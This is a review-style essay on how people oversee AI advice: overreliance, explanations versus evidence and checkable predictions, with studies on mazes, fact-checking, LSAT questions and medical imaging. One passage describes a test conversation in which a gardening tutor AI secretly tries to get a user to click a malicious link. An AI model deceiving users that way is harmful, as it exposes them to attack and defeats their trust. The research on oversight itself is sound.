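| Hard maze, bare answer | 40 | 20 | Same as solving | Accept |
| Hard maze, written directions | 40 | 20 | 34 | Accept |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 40 | 20 | 43 | Check |
| Easy maze, bare answer | 40 | 49 | Same as solving | Solve alone |
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 40 | 49 | 48.8 | Solve alone |

On the hard maze, a rational participant accepts every wrong answer without the highlighted path and none with it, and final accuracy rises from 80% to 96%. On the easy maze, the path changes nothing because the participant would solve it anyway. The same pattern appeared in the experiments, though less sharply, because real people differ in how much they mind the effort.

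Under this model, a rational overseer of a very accurate AI stops checking unless the check takes almost no effort or the stakes are high. If the AI were right 99% of the time, checking a hard maze would be worth at most 0.2 cents, and following even the highlighted path would not be worth the effort. The formula counts only the overseer's own stakes. A hospital may lose far more from a bad dosing rule than its pharmacist does, and would then want more checking than the pharmacist has reason to do. But B includes more than money. Participants in the first experiment earned the same whether they were right or wrong, and the highlighted paths still helped them.

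Few existing kinds of explanation are much easier to check than the task is to do. Vasconcelos makes this point in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, and suggests that "maybe we need to build some."

### A path and a list of features

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, they think it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer. A valid route through a maze would be just as useful if the AI had guessed the exit and found the route afterwards.

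Most explanations in the research literature are quite different from a route through a maze. They typically list the features that most influenced the answer. A tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend might report that it gave most weight to age and past arrests. A judge can consider whether those features seem sensible, but can't tell from them what the defendant will do. The format of an explanation matters less than whether the reader can use it to check the answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer at once. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights the opening praise, the reader may miss the reviewer's conclusion that the film was terrible.

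Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five cases where they judged that people could check the answer, and in only three of the other 24. In those three, which include Bansal and colleagues' two tasks, people did just as well without an explanation, when they saw only the AI's answer or its answer and confidence.

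That split is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the outcomes were published, and some of their judgements could have gone the other way. For example, they count written arguments about long documents as uncheckable in one study but as checkable in another, where people could question the AI. The survey is stronger evidence that lists of features rarely help than that checkability explains why.

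The reason is easier to see in an example of theirs. Two people sort images into 1,000 categories, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 50%. They get help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations show perfectly whether it is right. Each accepts the AI's answer when the check succeeds and otherwise works alone. If a is the AI's accuracy and h the person's, the result is

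a + (1 − a)h,

which comes to 82% for the first person and 55% for the second. Even a poor adviser helps if its good answers are easy to recognise. The formula assumes that the AI's successes are no more common on images the person would have got right anyway.

Many checks work in only one direction. A valid route proves that an exit is reachable, but a route through a wall doesn't prove that no valid one exists. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze where the person must decide which of three exits has the shortest route. Drawing the route to the recommended exit would hardly help, since the person would still have to look for shorter ones. They expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help more. But the person could compare only the routes shown, and would have to trust that each was the shortest to its exit.

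A highlighted path is close to a set of checkable predictions. Each step implies that no wall stands between two squares, and a person can see at a glance if that is false. The strongest evidence for explanations therefore comes from an explanation that works much like the predictions proposed to replace it. The pharmacist's explanation about ageing kidneys is more like the list of features, because every sentence in it can be true while the recommendation is wrong.

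Some answers can't be verified today in any format, such as whether a borrower will repay next year. Fok and Weld also use such cases to criticise the usual definition of overreliance. Two applicants might look identical on paper and receive the same correct-looking assessment, but then one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer was right to follow the AI in one case and wrong in the other. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Their objection applies to judging a single decision, but a high rate of accepted errors over many decisions still shows that an overseer is catching few of them.

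### When the overseer has nothing to check against

If Fok and Weld are right, highlighting influential words should help only people who can already judge the answer themselves. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people who read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. About half saw the words that had most influenced the AI for and against its answer. The researchers measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI help.

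On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlighted words accepted fewer wrong answers than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights accepted slightly more. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for acceptance (p = .039) but not for accuracy (p = .118), and the AI was wrong on only 14 of the biographies used in the study. Even on the easy ones, people with the AI chose its wrong answer more often than people without it.

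Highlights helped on easy biographies and highlighted paths helped on hard mazes, but these findings are compatible because the tasks are hard in different ways. A large maze takes more effort, but it has one solution, and anyone can follow a line to see if it hits a wall. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits both a professor and a psychologist, and knowing which words influenced the AI doesn't settle which is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that medical diagnosis is often hard in this second way.

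Mathematics should resemble the mazes, since a reader can check each line of a calculation. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a language model's answers to competition problems were right. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. With about 150 judgements in each format, that difference could easily be due to chance. The students had passed a maths test to take part, so the problems may have been like the easy mazes for them. Language models that had to judge without working through the problem improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the reasoning. They did about as well without it (85.0%) when they could work through the problem first.

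Zhu and colleagues then used language models as judges on a larger scale. They sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the judges had assessed it correctly without seeing the model's reasoning. They scored the reasoning by the judges' average accuracy across the four groups after reading it, so a judge that accepts every answer gives any model a score of 0.5. More accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because judges missed more of their errors. In one model family, training on human preferences reduced how often the reasoning helped judges catch wrong answers they had previously missed, from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training made faulty reasoning more fluent. The remaining errors may also have been harder ones.

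Rewriting the reasoning as numbered steps or in simpler words didn't reliably help the non-human judges, and neither did making low-confidence answers sound less certain. Adding new information did help, though the gains were modest. For maths problems, a model compared the reasoning with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, marking the claims that a stronger model had found doubtful raised it by 0.03 to 0.09.

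An experiment with people by Kim and colleagues (2025) supports the same conclusion. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and visible inconsistencies in wrong explanations were associated with less overreliance. The review separates features that make an answer easier to verify from features that only make it seem more authoritative. A single explanation can have both kinds of feature, which may be why experiments on "explanations" disagree so much.

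### Explanations against probabilities

None of this shows whether an explanation is better than telling people how sure the AI is. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Each visual puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and participants chose the missing panel from eight options. Each format had 20 participants, who answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. "Recovery" means rejecting a wrong AI answer and choosing the right one.

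| Task and format | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
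| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Probabilities look much better for catching errors on the visual puzzles, with 30 recoveries out of 80 decisions against 13 out of 80 for the lowest-scoring format. An earlier version of the paper treated the low figure as part of a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people more confident and more reliant without making them more accurate. The November 2026 version no longer builds its argument on that idea. It reports that neither recovery (p = .055) nor final accuracy differed significantly across the four kinds of AI help. A result so close to the usual threshold of .05 doesn't show that the formats are equally good, but comparing the best and worst of the four after seeing the results exaggerates the difference.

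The comparison also has a more basic problem, which is that the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles. The researchers chose the puzzles for each format separately so that each model would be right on six of ten. The two groups therefore saw different models make different mistakes, and one set of mistakes may have been easier to spot. The probabilities also pointed people to a second-best option, as probabilities did in Khanna and colleagues' medical experiment.

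On the LSAT questions, explanations from ChatGPT-5 did best by a wide margin. People who saw them agreed with more right answers and recovered from more wrong ones, and none of the experiments on medical advice achieved both. Their accuracy was 72.5%, which was significantly higher than with any other format and well above the AI's 60%. The study had no group working alone, so we can't tell whether they did better than unaided people would have, but Bansal and colleagues' participants scored 67% alone on a different selection of LSAT questions. The paper gives the same test statistic (22.30) for recovery as for accuracy, which is unlikely for two different measures, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

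The earlier version of the paper suggests that explanations worked here because words suit a verbal problem, whereas people have to translate a verbal account of a visual puzzle back into shapes, as they did with written directions through a maze. The prompt may also have mattered. It asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every answer choice, so participants may have been able to compare the case for each. An LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each sentence of an explanation against the text, whereas a pharmacist reading about kidney function can't be sure of having all the information needed to do the same.

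The probabilities were probably also less useful on the LSAT questions. According to the earlier version, ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not the answer was right. On the visual puzzles, DCNet's probabilities were more spread out and followed its accuracy more closely. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top option led the second by more than ten percentage points and the participant had decided the other cases. Participants who saw the probabilities and decided every case themselves were 60.5% accurate. The calculation reuses the same 20 people's answers, so it needs a proper test, but it suggests that a useful confidence figure can help more when it is used to choose which cases a person decides than when it is shown to that person.

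### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to get people to check is to change when they see the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and pauses are meant to interrupt snap judgements. Their 199 participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions with reasons and was correct about 75% of the time.

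Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. To make others think first, the researchers had them either decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

| Picking the high-carbohydrate ingredient | No AI | Shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
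| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first more than tripled their success when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen its advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also turned down more good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. The three ways of making people think first did not differ significantly from one another, so the study can't show that deciding first is better than a short wait.

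However, people rated the designs that made them think as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). They also trusted the AI a little less and were less keen to use the system, although neither difference was significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited from these designs.

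In the cost-benefit model, someone who decides first has already done the work of solving the problem. Comparing their answer with the AI's then takes almost no effort, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. But this check is only as good as their own answer. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then see the AI's answer, and then see an explanation. Alone, they were right 37.0% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer raised this to 49.8%, well short of the 76% accuracy the researchers had told them to expect from the AI. The explanation left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made them more confident. Because their own answers were usually wrong, a disagreement with the AI gave them little help in deciding which answer to believe.

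## Fact-checkers shown different versions of the same AI assistant

Experiments that compare formats often use a different AI for each one, as Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study did. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) avoided this problem by building one AI fact-checker and showing different parts of its output to different groups of people.

The task was to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini had given real users. Three trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth. The AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied out relevant quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and threw out runs that broke certain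 rules, such as requiring every quotation to match the search results word for word. The most common verdict in the remaining runs became the AI's answer, and the share of those runs that agreed with it became its confidence.

In the paper's sample output, the AI assessed a claim that strawberries provide a significant portion of the vitamin C people need each day. It quoted one page that gives the vitamin C in fresh strawberries as 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, another that gives it as 58.8 mg, and a third that gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg. In its reasoning, the AI used the 58.8 mg figure, ignored the range, and called the claim accurate with 95% confidence. A reader would need to see the quotations, not just the reasoning, to learn that 100 g of some strawberries would supply only an eighth of the daily need.

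### Sending the unsure cases to people

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when several people's ratings were combined by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote.

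Jain and colleagues therefore let the AI's answer stand on the other 1,638 sentences, where it was right about 92.4% of the time, and gave the 280 to people. If h is the people's accuracy on those, the combined accuracy is

(1,638 × 0.924 + 280h) / 1,918.

This comes to 89.3% with unassisted people, better than the AI or the people alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the result may be slightly worse on new sentences.

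By the same formula, even if the people had made no mistakes, the combined accuracy would have been only about 93.5%. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on sentences where it was confident, and people never saw those sentences.

### Nine displays

The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people with cases it was unsure about. Its ten groups averaged 72 people each, and everyone could still search the web. One group had no AI help. One saw the AI's search results, and another saw those results with the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw other parts of the output, ranging from the verdict alone to the evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence together. The last group saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, each complete except for the confidence. This is a one-round version of debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

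The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences. For discrimination, a rating counts as accepting the AI's verdict if it matched the verdict, even if the rater had not seen it. The approximate figures were calculated from the paper's overall accuracies and regression estimates.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 33 points |
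| Search results | about 72% | about 64% | 68.7% | about 36 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 43 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | about 31 |
| Two opposed outputs | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% | about 28 |

(A caption in the paper puts unassisted accuracy at 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3%, which also fits the separate figures for right and wrong verdicts.)

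Quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did much worse than they would have without it. These raters followed the AI's mistakes even though they could also see its quotations.

Stating the AI's confidence didn't prevent this. The AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, and on these sentences it was never above 62%. But when the verdict was wrong, people who saw only the verdict and the confidence figure did significantly worse than unassisted raters.

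The opposed outputs had no statistically significant effect. Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored them, since they contained twice as much text as any other display. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

The overall advantage of quotations is less certain than it appears in the table. Of nine comparisons with no help, only the one for quotations showed a significant gain (p = .023), so chance could have played a part. Quotations did significantly better than only two of the other displays, the opposed outputs and the verdict with confidence. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with new people, who could double their pay by being accurate, quotations raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.4%, but the increase was not significant.

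The harm from reasoning and verdicts is better established. It was statistically significant the first time (p < .001) and appeared again when people could earn the bonus. Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, but people there only had to trace a path, while these raters had to work out whether a web page settled a claim.

The best display also depends on which cases people receive. At the rates in the table, quotations give higher overall accuracy than the fuller display when the AI is right less than about 74% of the time, and lower accuracy above that. The AI was right on only about 60% of these sentences because the researchers had selected ones where its confidence was low. If an organisation sent every case to its staff, the fuller display might produce more correct decisions, even though staff would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

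### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings and took a majority vote to measure the combined system with quotations. People with quotations were now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%, two points higher than with unassisted people. But this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

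A third wave of experiments suggests that practice contributed to the earlier two-point gain. Unassisted individuals were now right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%, and their majority vote gave a combined accuracy of 90.3%. With quotations, the combined accuracy was about the same, at 90.5%. Practice may therefore explain half or more of the earlier gain, though the people who came back may also have been better at the task from the start.

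Raters shown the full display of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence were 70.0% accurate overall, about four points below unassisted raters (p = .004). The same display without confidence had no significant effect.

Experienced raters probably gained little from the AI's quotations because they could find the same pages themselves. If so, the quotations mainly helped newer raters, who were bad at searching. An organisation with experienced fact-checkers would then have less reason to show them the quotations and more reason to hide the AI's verdicts.

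### Two candidate answers or a share of the work

Sending people the cases an AI is unsure about works only if the AI's confidence shows where it is likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) tested this approach on questions about science, long stories, web searches, logic puzzles and conversations with deceptive AI assistants. Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also directed this one.

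The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of unassisted people was right 49.9% of the time. Combining the two raised accuracy to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to confirm that gain. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

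Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, the AI broke a question into about nine smaller ones, asked a person to answer those it was unsure about, and combined all the answers.

| Accuracy on 122 low-confidence questions | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
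|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Shared subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing two answers helped significantly only when the AI's first choice was right. People adopted one of its suggestions 77% of the time when that choice was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so the second option did not make them much more selective.

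According to the paper's introduction, both methods improved people's accuracy, but its own figures show that people who shared subtasks did slightly worse than people with no help. Results varied widely between tasks. On the 20 questions that required several facts from the web, sharing the work raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 45% to 55%, though that is a small sample. On the 17 deception questions, it produced no right answers. In one of the conversations, a gardening tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI divided the task into questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A person could look up the answer to each of these questions, but getting them all right would have revealed nothing about the tutor.

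### Passages and links

An earlier study found the same contrast between evidence and explanations with a much weaker AI. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers, in five groups of only 16, to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be misleading. Some workers saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages, and others saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time.

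| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 33 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | 29 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 |

People were almost as accurate overall with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%). Those with passages were better at telling ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones, but they took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. Adding an explanation to the passages saved no time and seems to have made people somewhat worse at catching errors, though the difference was not significant. The passages contained everything needed to check the claim in only 81.5% of cases.

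Many products show links instead of passages. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their study, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| | Neither | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
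| Agreed when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination | −11 points | −5 | +5 | +3 |

The negative figures arose because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Links were the only addition that clearly reduced agreement with wrong answers, yet 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and most of them still got the answer wrong. Quoting the relevant passage on the screen would save readers from having to find it through a link.

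In Kim and colleagues' study, three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with the three self-contradicting answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the other nine. Si and colleagues also found that when people rightly rejected an explanation from ChatGPT, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. With only three examples in Kim and colleagues' study, the size of the effect is uncertain, but it fits the maze results, in which people noticed a mistake they could see at a glance.

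### Evidence with no recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that AI tools for important decisions stop giving recommendations by default. He compares two imaginary friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you have in mind, then lists the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller argues that most explainable AI resembles Bluster, because it justifies its own answer and offers little help to someone who doubts it. He calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI".

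Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It rules out four of seven possible conditions and lets the doctor explore the other three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for that condition, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent colour change as evidence against. The doctor makes the diagnosis. Miller expects this approach to suit decisions that are rare and serious enough to justify the time. He also admits that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too.

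Tests of the idea have had mixed results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who saw evidence without a recommendation relied less on wrong answers than people who received recommendations. They also gave more accurate probabilities, as measured by the Brier score (the squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true), and took about as long. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and its participants made little use of the evidence, as Miller had feared. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared five designs with 290 people judging whether a theme was present, and found that the designs led to similar performance but different biases.

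Jain and colleagues see their result as support for Miller, but none of their displays quite matches his proposal. The AI selected its quotations while reaching a verdict, so they may have favoured one side and let readers guess the verdict. The two opposed outputs gave evidence for both sides, but readers had to find it among reasoning and verdicts. No group saw only quotations for and against each sentence.

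### Is a quotation a checkable prediction?

"This page says X" is a checkable prediction, since anyone can test it by opening the page. But in the DeepMind study, that check would have succeeded whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong, because software had already removed every run with an invented quotation. The odds that the AI was right on the 280 sentences were about 1.5 to 1, and confirming that a quotation was genuine would not have changed them.

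The quotations helped because of their content. To use them, a rater had to decide whether the page was trustworthy, whether it settled the claim, and whether another page might contradict it. The display included a warning that the quotations, though genuine, might be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant". A checkable prediction requires much less judgment from the reader, because its success or failure is itself a reason to trust or doubt the answer. Evidence is therefore better treated as a third format, separate from explanations and checkable predictions.

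This is less clear for an AI that sometimes invents its sources. If it invents them more often when its answer is wrong, a genuine quotation is some reason to trust the answer, and a fake one is a stronger reason to reject it. But software can check whether a quotation is genuine before anyone sees it, so a person's time is better spent on what the quotation means.

The AI could also turn its evidence into a prediction that would cast doubt on its claim if false. For the strawberries, it might have stated, "No page I found gives a figure below 20 mg per 100 g." A lower figure would count against the claim because 20 mg is half of an adult's daily need. The first quotation gives a range of 5 to 50 mg, so the prediction is false. A rater could see this by comparing two numbers, without having to notice unprompted that the range matters. Someone would still have to choose the 20 mg threshold,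 and a careless choice could make the test too easy or too hard.

Quotations also work only when someone has already written down the relevant facts, so they can't show how next month's patients on Ward 6 will respond to the new interval.

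## Brain scans and tissue images: making a model state things that can be tested

A doctor can't check an AI's reading of a brain scan against a quotation, because no web page records whether a particular patient is developing Alzheimer's disease. Patil and Heinrichs (2022), in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, suggest having the AI also predict things the doctor already knows about the patient. A neural network that looks for Alzheimer's disease in an MRI scan would estimate the patient's age and sex too, from the scan alone. The doctor has both on file and would notice at once if the network took a 50-year-old man for an 80-year-old woman.

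The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment. Patil and Heinrichs expect the most powerful networks to become too complex for anyone to explain. They note that expert systems, an older kind of AI, struggled partly because human experts found it hard to describe how they reached their decisions.

### Several predictions from one summary of the scan

The network first turns the scan into a long list of numbers, which researchers call a latent representation. In the proposed design, separate final stages compute the diagnosis, age and sex from this same list. If the list represents the patient's brain badly, perhaps because the patient moved in the scanner, all three outputs should be less accurate. Correct age and sex outputs are therefore some evidence that the list is sound and that the diagnosis is correct. They would be much weaker evidence if three separate networks produced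 the outputs, since one network could be good at estimating age while another was bad at diagnosis.

Patil and Heinrichs accept that the network could be wrong about everything at once, but they consider this very unlikely if the predictions are "somewhat independent of each other". The age and sex predictions must still depend on whether the representation is sound, or their success would be no evidence about the diagnosis. The useful kind of independence is that, if the representation is unsound, one lucky success doesn't make the next more likely.

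They also propose tasks at which the network ought to fail. Suppose most of the Alzheimer's patients in the training data had their scans at one hospital. The network might learn to recognise that hospital's scanner instead of the disease. To prevent this, developers could train the network so that nobody can identify the hospital from its representation, and then check that its guesses about the hospital are no better than chance. This test needs many patients, because a network guessing between two hospitals will be right half the time. Developers can use the test to detect that a network has learned a shortcut, but it doesn't show doctors whether a particular diagnosis is wrong.

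A patient's sex can't easily serve both as a check on the network and as a protection against sex bias. Patil and Heinrichs suggest that predicting sex would protect against this bias, but a network that predicts sex well has the information it would need to treat men and women differently. Removing that information would prevent this, but it would also leave the doctor with one fewer check.

Their main objection to their own method is that nobody knows which extra predictions to choose. Different diseases would need different ones, and a poor choice would make the method "just a gimmick". Extra predictions that depend on other features of the scan could also make the diagnosis less accurate. They concede that the network would remain as opaque as before, and they offer the method for cases where explanation may be impossible.

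### What three correct predictions are worth

Suppose that 10% of diagnoses are wrong, and that a diagnosis is wrong exactly when the representation is unsound. Each extra prediction succeeds 95% of the time with a sound representation and 50% of the time with an unsound one. If three predictions succeed independently, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong falls to

(0.1 × 0.5³) / (0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.95³) = 1.6%.

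If the three always succeed or fail together, they are worth no more than one, and the chance of error falls only to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 5.5%.

If the predictions succeed equally often whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, the chance of error stays at 10%. The table shows what each case would mean for 1,000 patients. The last column applies if every extra prediction succeeds 95% of the time.

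| Of 1,000 patients | Independent | Fully correlated | Unrelated to the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all three checks | 784 | 905 | 857 |
| Wrong diagnoses among them | 12.5 (1.6%) | 50 (5.5%) | 86 (10%) |
| Fail at least one check | 216 | 95 | 143 |
| Wrong diagnoses among them | 87.5 (41%) | 50 (53%) | 14 (10%) |

Even in the best case, most diagnoses that fail a check are correct, so a failed check is a reason to review the diagnosis rather than reject it.

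Real errors probably have a mixture of causes. A blurred scan would spoil every prediction, but a network that has never learned the early signs of a disease could still predict age and sex accurately. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* gives an example of the second kind, reporting that models trained to detect the spread of breast cancer in tissue images may overlook small tumours. A small tumour changes little of the image, so it would be unlikely to affect other predictions.

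Suppose that 20 of the 100 wrong diagnoses come from faults that spoil the whole representation, and 80 from a failure to recognise the disease. About 71 of the 100 would pass all three checks, and the error rate among patients who pass would be 8.4%. The split is invented, but a network that already works well on ordinary scans is probably closer to the last column of the table than to the first. A network might even be right about everything a doctor can check and wrong elsewhere. This possibility matters more with software agents.

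Predicting sex is a weak test because a broken network still succeeds half the time. If a broken network would come within a few years of the patient's age only 10% of the time, one correct age estimate would cut the chance of error to about 1.2%, lower than three checks as weak as sex would together. An even better test would be to predict something that depends on the same damage as the disease, such as the patient's score on a memory test. One drawback of using age is that Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, as ageing does, so a sound network might overestimate the age of a patient who has the disease.

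A hospital could measure all this instead of assuming it. Patil and Heinrichs suggest training a second model on past patients whose diagnoses are known. It would take the predictions as input and estimate how far to trust each new diagnosis. That would show how often the checks succeed when the diagnosis is wrong, which the method depends on.

### A heat map that staining can refute

Age and sex have no direct bearing on whether a patient has a disease, so a more direct approach is to have the model state something about the disease itself that a laboratory can test. Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models*, did this with tissue samples from patients with bowel cancer. Many AI tools for pathology produce a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most. A pathologist can judge whether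 the map looks sensible, but usually nobody has said what would make it wrong.

In their framework, a model f receives data x and returns two things,

f(x) = (y, h),

where y is the answer and h is something a person can interpret, here the heat map. The map alone is not yet an explanation. It becomes one when the researchers add a hypothesis that connects it to the physical sample, such as "the highlighted areas are tumour". Because the hypothesis concerns the tissue rather than the image, a second experiment on the same tissue can refute it. The framework also describes a stricter design, in which the model computes its answer from the map alone, so that y = g(h).

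Schuhmacher and colleagues built a network of the stricter kind. Its training labels showed only whether each image came from a cancer sample, not where the tumour was. The network scored every point of the image between 0 and 1, and a final stage added up the scores. For a cancer image, training fully rewarded the network if the total came to between 5% and 95% of the tissue. The upper limit kept it from marking everything. For a healthy image, training rewarded it for marking nothing. To do well on both, the network had to find structures that appear only in cancer samples.

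The images came from an infrared microscope, which leaves the tissue unaltered, so the researchers could later stain the same samples with the two dyes that pathologists routinely use. A pathologist then marked the tumour and the tissue associated with it. The paper also proposes a molecular test, which the team did not carry out. A laser would cut out the highlighted areas for genome sequencing, and if the hypothesis is true, those areas should contain more mutations than the rest of the tissue.

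The network distinguished cancer from healthy tissue with 99.1% accuracy on whole slides from patients it had not seen before. Its maps agreed much less well with the pathologist's, with an average Dice score of 0.63. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers report that the network's areas consistently lay inside the pathologist's. For a single slide, a score of 0.63 would therefore mean that the network marked about 46% of the area the pathologist did.

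An answer can be right even when the testable claim that comes with it is only roughly true. The network classed a slide as cancer if it marked more than 5% of the tissue, so it could miss half the tumour and still answer correctly. Schuhmacher and colleagues call the agreement good and attribute some of the gap to poor image quality, which made the pathologist's work harder. They may be right, but they don't say what score would have refuted the hypothesis. Without such a score, a disappointing result can always be read as partial support. A sharper claim would have been that at least 90% of the highlighted area will be tumour or associated tissue, and the network might well have met that standard.

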